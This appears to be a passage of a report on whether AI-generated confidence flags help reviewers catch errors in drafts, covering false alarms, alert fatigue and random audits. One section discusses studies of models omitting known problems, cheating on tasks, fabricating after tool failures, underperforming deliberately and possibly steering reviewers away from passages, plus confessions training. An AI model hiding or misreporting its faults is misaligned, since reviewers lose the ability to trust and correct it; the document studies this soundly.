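The number of missed errors can fall while the damage they do rises. At 60 per cent recall, the tool flags six of the briefing's ten errors. If all ten are equally hard to spot, a reviewer without flags misses, on average, three of those six and two of the other four. A reviewer with flags misses 1.2 and 2.8. With flags, then, the reviewer misses 1.8 fewer errors of the kind the tool can detect, but 0.8 more of the kind it can't.

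Flags therefore do more harm than good once an unflagged error is more than 2.25 times (1.8 ÷ 0.8) as harmful as a flagged one. That could easily happen if the tool is good at flagging citation errors but misses errors in reasoning. A wrong page number in a footnote may embarrass the council, but a bad inference about van traffic could lead it to adopt the wrong policy. At 80 per cent recall, the threshold rises to 6, because the tool leaves fewer errors unflagged.

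### Time spent on false alarms

Precision doesn't appear in the break-even formula, but it affects both detection rates because checking false alarms takes up the reviewer's time. If the tool flags 6 of the 10 errors with a precision of 20 per cent, it places 30 flags, and 24 of them are false alarms. Checking all 30 at two minutes each takes 60 minutes, so a reviewer with 90 minutes for the briefing has 30 left for everything else.

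A lower threshold for flagging catches more errors but adds false alarms. For the table below, suppose a reviewer finds 1 per cent of the unflagged errors for each minute left after checking flags, up to 50 per cent. This matches the earlier example, in which the reviewer finds 50 per cent of errors when the draft has no flags, and 30 per cent of unflagged errors with 30 minutes left.

| Recall | Precision | Flags | Minutes left for other text | Errors that get through |
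|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 70 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 20% | 30 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 16% | 45 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 10% | 80 | 0 | 6.4 |

The tool with the lowest recall gives the best result because it leaves the reviewer enough time to read the rest of the briefing. With 80 flags, the reviewer runs out of time after checking 45 and does worse than with no flags. The last row assumes that the reviewer checks flags in the order they appear in the briefing. If the reviewer started with the most doubtful passages, the result would be about the same as in the row above.

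Two minutes is also optimistic for a claim that the reviewer has to look up. At ten minutes per check, 30 flags would take five hours. The translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues suggests that the time needed depends on the type of error. On medical abstracts, two-thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them than in a later task without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds worked faster with highlights. The researchers think the highlights may have led translators to check terminology in the abstracts, while many errors in the posts were stylistic and quick to fix.

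False alarms can also create errors. In the example, flagging at 60 per cent recall prevents one error per briefing but places 24 flags on correct passages. If the reviewer turns one of those passages into a mistake, the flags no longer reduce the total number of errors.

### Errors that reviewers would have found anyway

In the model so far, all errors are equally hard to find. In practice, a tool may flag mainly obvious errors, such as an impossible date, that a careful reader would have noticed anyway. Suppose that without flags a reviewer finds 70 per cent of the six errors the tool can detect and 20 per cent of the four it can't, which is still 5 out of 10. If flags raise the first rate to 80 per cent and lower the second to 10 per cent, the reviewer finds 5.2 errors. The tool's recall is 60 per cent, as before, but the reviewer finds only 0.2 more errors with flags, rather than one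 more.

This also makes d2 easy to misread. If an office's reviewers catch 80 per cent of flagged errors but only 20 per cent of unflagged ones, they may be neglecting unflagged text, or the unflagged errors may be harder to spot.

The translation experiment provides some evidence of this overlap. The automatic highlights marked 12 to 20 per cent of the text, but they covered a larger share of the characters that translators without highlights changed: 35 to 37 per cent in Italian and 24 to 31 per cent in Dutch. The researchers concluded that the highlights for Italian often marked problems that translators would have edited anyway.

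People may also make poor use of good information. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an automated aid gave people a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty, much as a confidence flag does. The aid was fairly accurate, but people combined its advice with their own judgement much less efficiently than pairs of human collaborators combined theirs. A tool's measured accuracy therefore poorly predicts how much it will improve a reviewer's work.

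### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance, terms set out in Meyer's 2004 paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance is relaxing when none does. A reviewer complies by checking the flagged 38 per cent figure, and relies on the tool by skimming the van-traffic sentence because it has no flag. Compliance mainly affects d1, and reliance mainly affects d2.

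If false alarms affected only compliance and missed problems affected only reliance, an office could set the threshold by deciding which response it cared about more. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the effects are separate in this way. In their study, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left a permitted range, which it did in half of the trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that gave spoken warnings, and the researchers told people with a faulty aid which kind of mistake it would make.

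| Aid | Recall | Precision | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.4 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 100% | 56% | 2.04 | 1.9 seconds |
| Many misses | 20% | 100% | 2.61 | 0.9 seconds |

People whose aid gave many false alarms were significantly worse at telling real failures from normal readings than people with no aid, even though their aid caught every failure. They responded slowly to correct warnings and wrongly agreed with about a third of the false ones. People whose aid missed most failures were not significantly worse than people with no aid, and they caught about 95 per cent of the failures their aid missed.

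False alarms also reduced reliance. When the aid was silent, people in the false-alarm group tracked the target less accurately than people with a perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may weaken trust in the whole system.

A reviewer of drafts is in a similar position, because checking a flag exposes a false alarm, while an overlooked error may never come to light. Reviewers can therefore learn from experience how precise the flags are without learning how complete they are. They could end up trusting a tool with high precision and low recall more than they should. The students avoided this mistake, probably because the researchers had told them what to expect and a colour signal after each trial showed whether they had been right.

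The experiment had only eight people in each group, and the false-alarm aid interrupted 9 in 10 trials. A silent highlight in a document is less disruptive than a voice. But the result shows that a tool with complete recall can still do harm.

### Is there a minimum accuracy for warnings?

In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 experiments that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that an aid starts to help once about 65 per cent of its responses are correct. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon put the threshold at 70 per cent.

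This threshold is of little use for drafts because it counts every passage correctly left unflagged as a success, so a tool that flagged nothing in a mostly correct draft would pass easily. Rein and colleagues met the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65 per cent test when they counted a large set of cases in which it correctly gave no warning, and failed when they counted none.

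They found no reliable link between the benefit of an aid and its recall or precision alone. In one visual search experiment, an aid with 75 per cent recall and 23 per cent precision helped people considerably. In a flight simulation, an aid with 100 per cent recall and 56 per cent precision did serious harm. The flight simulation's figures match those of the gauge experiment, so it is probably the published version of the same work. People in the visual search experiment could check a place on the screen in a moment, whereas the students in the simulation had to interpret a difficult gauge while doing another task. Low precision may matter much less when dismissing a false alarm takes almost no effort.

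Only 2 of the 12 experiments showed any harm, and both came from the same research group. That is mildly encouraging for flags, but the experiments used tasks such as driving, baggage screening and flying, and most measured overall performance.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have used imperfect warnings on a large scale for years. Software can show an alert when a clinician prescribes two drugs that may interact, and the clinician can accept or override it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and found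 a rate of 90 per cent. Rates were high even where software changes had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In an emergency department study described by Pharmaceutical Press, only 28 of 382 alerts over 10 months were clinically appropriate, a precision of 7.3 per cent. Staff overrode more than 90 per cent of the alerts, and the researchers considered their response appropriate in most cases. Flags on a draft with very few errors could be almost as imprecise.

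Staff may stop looking closely enough to recognise the few alerts that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians overlook correct ones too. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent in one study to more than 90 per cent in another. Only 5 of the 44 studies they reviewed measured what happened to patients, so high override rates are much better documented than the harm they cause.

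In the break-even model, alert fatigue lowers d1, the share of flagged errors that reviewers find. If reviewers grow so used to false flags that d1 falls to 50 per cent, the share of errors they find in a draft without flags, break-even recall rises to 100 per cent. In that case, even flags that marked every error would not reduce the number of errors that get through.

The number of alerts seems to matter as well as their accuracy. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses weren't assigned to these groups, so a busier ward could explain both the alerts and the overrides.

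Cutting the number of alerts can help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, of which 92 per cent were clinically insignificant and only about four mattered. After the centre redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent, staff accepted the system better. This doesn't prove that patients were safer, because the cut could have removed some important alerts.

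Deciding which alerts to cut is difficult because a wrong override can be serious, so designers often choose high recall, and doctors may disagree about which alerts are safe to remove, according to *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*. The paper also describes a machine learning system that predicted which alerts doctors would override with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy. But if doctors habitually override a correct alert, software that learns from their behaviour may remove it. Similarly, a drafting tool that learned from dismissed flags could hide the errors that reviewers tend to dismiss.

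High override rates aren't inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrow alert about anti-inflammatory drugs for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. The rate stayed between 34 and 40 per cent from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Across specialties, it ranged from 4 per cent in emergency care to 57 per cent in rheumatology.

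Clinicians overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients whose records listed a previous drug of this type, but only about 4 per cent of other alerts. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken such a drug could take it again. Reviewers might likewise dismiss a flag on a figure that appeared in last year's briefing, even if nobody checked it then.

Clinicians usually know the patient and the drugs, so they can often recognise an irrelevant alert more easily than a reviewer can recognise a false flag on a source they must look up. Some translators who worked with Sarti and colleagues called the highlights "more of an eye distraction" because the highlights often didn't mark real mistakes. But the translators had the original text beside them, so they could recognise a false alarm quickly.

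### Which quantities have been measured for AI drafts?

Experiments with AI text and machine translation provide partial values for the model, but from different tasks and people.

| Quantity | Closest measurements | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (r) | Obeso and colleagues' best probe caught 72% of invented details in long answers | Faulty reasoning, omissions and unusual provisions |
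| Without flags (d0) | Accenture staff found 17% of omissions; translators edited 44% of planted errors | False statements in a briefing or contract |
| Flagged errors (d1) | Accenture staff with a list of omissions found 48 to 54% | A separate rate for flagged false statements |
| Unflagged errors (d2) | Three planted translation errors and one coding fault | Enough errors and people for a reliable rate |
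| Time per flag | Total time spent on a summary or translation | Time to check a correct flag and a false one |

Combining these figures in one formula would give a precise but largely meaningless answer, because they measure different things, such as recall for invented names and the detection rate for missing business facts.

In the worst-case version of the model, reviewers find none of the omissions left off the list. If Accenture's 54 per cent is close to the detection rate for listed omissions, break-even recall for omissions is at most 17 ÷ 54, or about 31 per cent, so a list containing a third of the real omissions would still help.

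The worst case is less helpful for errors that reviewers already find half the time, and the missing value for d2 matters most for these errors. By a standard calculation, an experiment with an 80 per cent probability of detecting a fall in d2 from 50 to 30 per cent would need about 90 chances to catch an unflagged error in drafts with flags and 90 chances to catch the same errors in drafts without them. With four unflagged errors in each draft, that means at least 23 reviewers in each group, and probably more, because a reviewer who catches one error is more likely to catch the others.

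## Can the system that wrote the draft be relied on to flag it?

The system that wrote the draft can't be relied on alone to flag it. A model can point out some of the weak passages in its own draft but may miss others. Its training may also have rewarded it for reporting few problems, or for flagging trivia. A system with aims of its own could steer the reviewer away from a passage.

Many experiments have shown that models fail to recognise errors. Experiments also show that models leave out problems they can identify when asked, and that changing the balance of rewards changes how much a small model reports. Nobody seems to have shown a model flagging trivia to win approval, or placing flags to keep a reviewer away from a particular passage, so both remain conjecture.

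### Errors that the model doesn't recognise

Recent models still often overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer nearly the same confidence score, which is harder to correct than overconfidence by a constant amount. In the "buried evidence" version of the test, the published figures cover 123 of its answers. Flagging those below 90 per cent confidence would mark five answers, four of them wrong, and miss 22 other wrong answers, giving a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of about 15 per cent.

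Models misjudge longer pieces of work too. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their own scores on hidden tests. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average and predicted high scores even on tasks they had failed. The newer Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points, so a correction that suits one model may be wrong for its successor.

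An inflated confidence score can still help a reviewer decide what to check first. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model's estimates of its chance of success averaged 62 per cent, and it resolved about 10 per cent of the conjectures, but it tended to give higher estimates to the ones it resolved.

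Some results are better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which used 200 multiple-choice questions, two models were better calibrated than the human tester, although newer models didn't always beat older ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well on 100 trivia questions, with an AUROC of about 0.95 for both models tested. On claims from biographies, which are more like a draft, the gap in confidence between supported and contradicted claims was only modest. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also moved 4 to 9 per cent of the trivia answers across a threshold of 0.8, so the same draft could get different flags if somebody reworded the prompt.

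Reviewers also cannot rely on a model's unprompted hedges to flag errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. About 75 per cent of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Of the answers that did have a hedge, 64 per cent were wrong.

### How scoring rewards guesses

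Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting doubt and one gave partial credit.

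They propose to state a confidence target, t, in the question and to subtract points for errors:

> penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a target of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80 per cent sure, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, on average, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. At 95 per cent, answering scores 0.5 points on average, so the model should answer.

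The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that test scores cause the overconfidence in any particular model. Kalai and colleagues offer some supporting evidence from GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matched it less closely afterwards. Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and that models trained on those ratings learn the same preference.

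The closest evidence on flags themselves comes from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which trained small models to report whether code was buggy. The table gives results for a three-billion-parameter coding model. The reward ratio sets the balance between the incentives.

| Reward ratio | Buggy code reported as buggy | Correct code reported as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
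| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model stopped reporting bugs within 100 training steps. At 3.00, it caught nearly all of them but failed to clear more than half of the correct code. A second small model followed the same pattern. Training can therefore make a model flag too little or too much, and an office that buys a drafting tool cannot see which balance its maker chose.

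A tool might also learn to flag misplaced commas and doubtful page numbers, because a list of correct flags on minor points looks diligent and takes the reviewer little effort to check. That would fit the finding that AI code reviews helped developers find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious ones they found, although nobody has traced that result to training for approval.

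### Known problems that go unreported

A system can omit a flag even when it has the information that calls for one. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave 100 invented work logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, an assistant had run a narrow search and then a broader one whose results never arrived. Each log ended with a question that only the broader search could answer.

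In a preliminary check, Rocchia asked the model directly whether any results were missing, and it said yes for all 110 logs. When it had a question to answer and wasn't asked about missing results, it didn't mention the gap in 73 of 100 answers. Adding "Be honest in your response" cut that to 9, but most answers then mentioned the gap as a caveat and still used the old data.

Rocchia also tried something close to an annotated draft. The model had to follow its answer with a structured record that included a section for unresolved matters. In 70 of 100 cases, the model declared in the record that nothing was unresolved. When the answer didn't mention the missing results, the record never did either. A briefing that cites the drone survey after a failed search could also end with "Open issues: none", and the reviewer would mistake that line for a second check.

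One researcher ran this experiment on one model, and another model labelled the answers. Rocchia relabelled a sample by hand and agreed with 46 of 48 labels on whether the answer mentioned the gap, so the main result looks sound. The result suggests asking the system a specific question ("Did any search fail?") before trusting a general list of concerns.

Other experiments found similar omissions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. In 264 episodes of cheating, the model clearly explained the conflict to the user 72 times (27 per cent). *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10 to 25 per cent of cases where a tool failed, agents made up either a value or a reason for not giving one. Agents reported the failure honestly when their input plainly stated it. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut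 dishonest reports about tenfold, so a hidden aim is a poor explanation for them.

The evidence that a system might protect a passage on purpose is weaker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained versions of a model to hold different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. The version that expected a reward for honesty broke an explicit promise 9 per cent of the time, far less often than the version that expected a reward for finishing the task. If flagging depended on such beliefs, a tool might flag well during an office's trial and less well afterwards. But the experiment didn't involve flags, and it shows that the model responded to expected rewards, not that it planned to mislead a reader.

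Asking the model about its habits wouldn't settle whether it can be relied on to flag its own drafts. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct descriptions of how they would behave had almost no correlation (0.04) with what they did, and the descriptions understated harmful behaviour.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a model's incentive to stay silent about problems in its answers. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward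 it gained by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line on which people can turn themselves in and keep the proceeds. They expect confessions to work because an honest admission is easier to produce and to verify than a convincing lie. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader is more likely to earn the reward. But if a lie in the confession would also succeed half the time, while an admission backed by evidence would nearly always pass, the model does better to confess honestly.

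One of OpenAI's experiments fits this argument. The model had to alternate between 12-word and 18-word sentences, and it learned to fool a weak grader by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model reported nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. The share of faults it confessed depends on how often it broke its instructions overall, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't state. If it broke them in 44 per cent of cases, it would have confessed 90 per cent of those faults, but if it broke them in 11 per cent, it would have confessed only 60 per cent.

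Almost all the missed faults came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its mistake. This is the main limitation for a reviewer, since the method addresses the incentive to hide faults but not the model's ignorance of them. A confession might reveal that the model cited the noise survey without finding it, but it won't reveal that the 38 per cent figure is wrong if the model has learned it as a fact.

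Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. Most of those cases were borderline ones in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a limit on its release. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly when asked about a problem but not disclose problems people didn't think to ask about. Reviewers could easily fail to ask about an unusual combination of three ordinary licence provisions.

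A comment on the forum post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a grader can easily verify an admission of a fault, but verifying a claim that nothing is wrong takes as much work as checking the whole answer. Training is therefore likely to make a model's flags more trustworthy than the absence of flags elsewhere.

Models can also over-report their faults. On 8 of 40 questions in *Did you lie?* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B admitted to a habit of inventing citations, and two Qwen models did so on 1 of 40. The paper counted these as false confessions because nobody had trained the models to invent citations, though ordinary models do sometimes invent them.

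OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. The tests mostly concern models disobeying instructions and taking shortcuts, so it is unknown how many false statements a confession would catch in a long briefing.

### Using a separate checker

An office can instead give the draft to a second model, which isn't biased by having written it. But different models often make the same mistakes, so the second may miss the first's errors.

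Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. If an office pairs the two best models it can buy, their errors may be less independent than it expects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

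These figures cover only the questions that both the writer and the checker get wrong, so the checker would miss a smaller share of the writer's errors than 60 or 87 per cent. Suppose a writer makes 100 errors, and a checker answering the same questions independently gets 50 of them wrong. If its answers match the writer's on 60 per cent of those 50, it misses 30 errors. Its answers differ from the writer's on the other 70, and each difference is a reason for a flag, including the 20 cases where the checker is also wrong.

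Flagging disagreement between models may therefore be more useful than taking a majority vote. On the Colombian questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. But for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the models was right, so flagging every question on which they disagreed would have caught at least 90 per cent of the vote's errors. It would probably also have flagged many right answers, since one model in 15 can easily differ from the rest by accident.

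*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested checkers on material closer to a draft. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by the model that wrote the text | 42.7% |
| One by that model, one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair did significantly better than the same model twice, but not significantly better than GPT-5.4 twice, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper model from another company scored no higher than the model that wrote the draft did when reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40 per cent of the errors. The comparison needs repeating because none of Song's records for the same-model reviews contain the model's original output.

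Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found that replacing the auditing model in a fact-checking system with a larger one, or with one from another family, didn't make the verdicts more reliable or more independent. In their system, small open models proposed quotations for and against 300 real claims, and the auditor judged each quotation without seeing which side it was meant to support.

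Every model in that experiment was given the same evidence and none could search for more, which may be why changing the model made so little difference. A checker with access to a library catalogue, an official parcel table or the current by-laws has information that the writer may have lacked. For a council choosing a checker, that access could matter more than which company built the model. But it would not test the reasoning about van traffic, where two models may well accept the same weak argument.

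### Who sets the threshold

Somebody also has to decide how doubtful a claim must be before it gets a flag. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect the harm it does, but that this varies with the problem, the application and the users. The same is true of flags. In simple terms, a flag is worth placing when:

> chance of error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

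If missing an error is 20 times as bad as having to check a claim, the system should flag any claim with more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent. A vendor that sells the same tool to a law firm and a marketing agency can't choose one threshold that suits both.

The people who decide how much a tool flags may not be the ones harmed by the errors it misses. A vendor's customers notice false alarms at once but may never trace a missed error back to the tool, which gives the vendor a reason to flag less. Drafting staff may want a clean-looking document and could dismiss flags before the approver sees it. There is little public evidence on how often either happens. Configuration is neglected in a related area, though. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* audited nine prompts from agent frameworks and found that none included instructions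 for what the agent should do when a tool failed.

Fear of blame, by contrast, encourages too many flags. In the earlier example of a briefing with 80 flags, the reviewer had time to check 45. If a false figure is among the other 35, the vendor and the drafter can both point out that the reviewer was warned. Each extra flag protects them a little and takes another two minutes of the reviewer's time. Courts or employers may not accept that defence, but guidance such as British Columbia's already makes staff responsible for judging AI output.

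The approver has the best reason to weigh missed errors against false alarms, because the approver answers for the errors and depends on the reviewer's time. To choose a setting well, the approver needs to know how many errors the tool missed and how many false alarms it raised at each setting on the office's own past drafts, which a slider marked "sensitivity" doesn't show.

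## How can review be arranged so that unflagged text is still checked?

The most promising protection is to read the draft before the flags appear, then look up a random sample of the unflagged claims. Reading first prevents the flags from influencing where the reviewer looks, and the sample gives a rough estimate of how many errors the tool misses. An office can also plant errors, mark unchecked text as unchecked, or divide the work between staff and the approver. Most of the evidence for these arrangements comes from hospitals, airports and laboratory tasks, so their value for AI drafts is largely inferred.

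### Reading the draft before the flags appear

The system hides the flags while the reviewer reads the whole draft and notes anything doubtful. It then shows the flags, and the reviewer checks the flagged passages too. Because the flags are hidden during the first reading, a reviewer who doubts a sentence about van traffic, for example, can't dismiss the doubt on the grounds that the sentence has no flag.

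In the invented briefing, six of the 10 errors are flagged. A reviewer who sees the flags from the start finds 4.8 of the flagged errors and only 1.2 of the four unflagged ones, so they miss 4.0 in total. A reviewer who first reads as carefully as they would without flags finds 2.0 of the unflagged errors. If they still find 4.8 of the flagged ones, they miss only 3.2 in total. This assumes that they have time for both readings.

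Radiologists call this arrangement second-reader use. In concurrent use, the marks are visible from the start. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that several studies found concurrent use faster and only minimally less accurate, but that the data on chest scans are limited and the results vary. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* lists 12 comparisons of doctors' sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities they found) on chest images with and without concurrent AI. Sensitivity rose with AI in 11 of them. Overall sensitivity can rise even if doctors miss more of the abnormalities that the software didn't mark, so these results don't show that concurrent flags are safe for a draft.

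Experiments on AI advice also favour thinking first, though not consistently. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who made a provisional decision before seeing the advice relied less on wrong recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) calls such steps "cognitive forcing" and reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

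*From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), compared the two orders directly. Seventy American doctors each received up to six diagnostic cases. Some could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start, and others wrote down their own answers before consulting it.

| | AI opinion first | Doctor's opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

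Neither difference was statistically significant. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 percentage points. Thinking before seeing the AI's opinion therefore had no visible benefit here. This may be partly because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors lost little by following it. A tool that misses four in ten errors is a much less reliable guide to the unflagged part of a draft.

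In the trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not follow the procedure. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. The AI also seemed to rely on the doctors' answers, despite instructions to analyse each case independently. A drafting tool should therefore place its flags before it has access to the reviewer's notes.

Reviewers may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome.

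The main objection is that a reviewer who knows flags are coming may skim the first reading. If they find only 30 per cent of the unflagged errors, the benefit in the invented briefing disappears. A compulsory delay probably wouldn't solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people searched pictures for rare targets. People still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they had to wait before answering. Showing them which areas they hadn't looked at did not make their searches more thorough.

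Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target worked much better, although the problem returned when they then had to judge whether that item was the target. A drafting system could likewise hide the flags until the reviewer has named the most doubtful claim in each section. The reviewer would then look up that claim, which is safer than judging it by eye.

No published experiment appears to compare these orders on AI drafts, but a medical study has a design that could be copied. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers examined each bowel scan three times, at least a month apart: once unaided, once with computer marks shown from the start, and once with the marks shown after an unaided reading.

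### Random checks of unflagged claims

A program picks some of the unflagged claims at random, and a member of staff looks up each one, even if it seems right. This can expose a false but plausible parcel figure, which careful reading alone can't do.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking the flagged claims gives no information about the rest. If two drafts have the same flagged passages, but every unflagged claim is true in one and false in the other, a reviewer who checks only the flags will get identical results for both. Those results therefore can't put any limit on the number of missed errors.

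Suppose a draft has 200 unflagged claims, and staff check 20 of them and find nothing wrong. If m of the 200 claims are wrong, the chance that a random 20 will include none of them is:

> (200 − m)/200 × (199 − m)/199 × … × (181 − m)/181

If 26 of the 200 claims were wrong, the chance that a random check of 20 would find none of them is about 5.3 per cent. With 27 wrong claims, it is about 4.7 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the office therefore can't rule out 26 wrong claims, or 13 per cent of the 200. All 26 would be among the 180 unchecked claims, so 14.4 per cent of those would be wrong.

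A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of checks that found no error. Here it gives 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent. Multiplying by √(180 ÷ 199) to allow for the small number of claims lowers this to about 14 per cent.

The reviewer can use the same sample to estimate flag recall. Suppose the reviewer has also checked every flag in the draft and found 16 real errors. If up to 26 more errors could remain in the unflagged text, recall could be as low as 16 ÷ (16 + 26), or 38 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for larger samples.

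| Unflagged claims checked, none wrong | Wrong claims that could remain | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 (13%) | 38% |
| 50 | 10 (5%) | 62% |
| 100 | 4 (2%) | 80% |

If one of the first 20 claims had been wrong, the best single estimate would be that 10 of the 200 were wrong and that recall was 16 ÷ 26, or about 62 per cent. The true number of errors could be much higher. If staff check only some of the flags, they need to choose those at random too, and the estimate becomes less certain.

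Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attach two conditions to this calculation. The office must choose the tool's settings before anyone sees the sample's results, and if it later changes the threshold because of those results, it needs a new sample. The basic method also assumes that the checkers make no mistakes.

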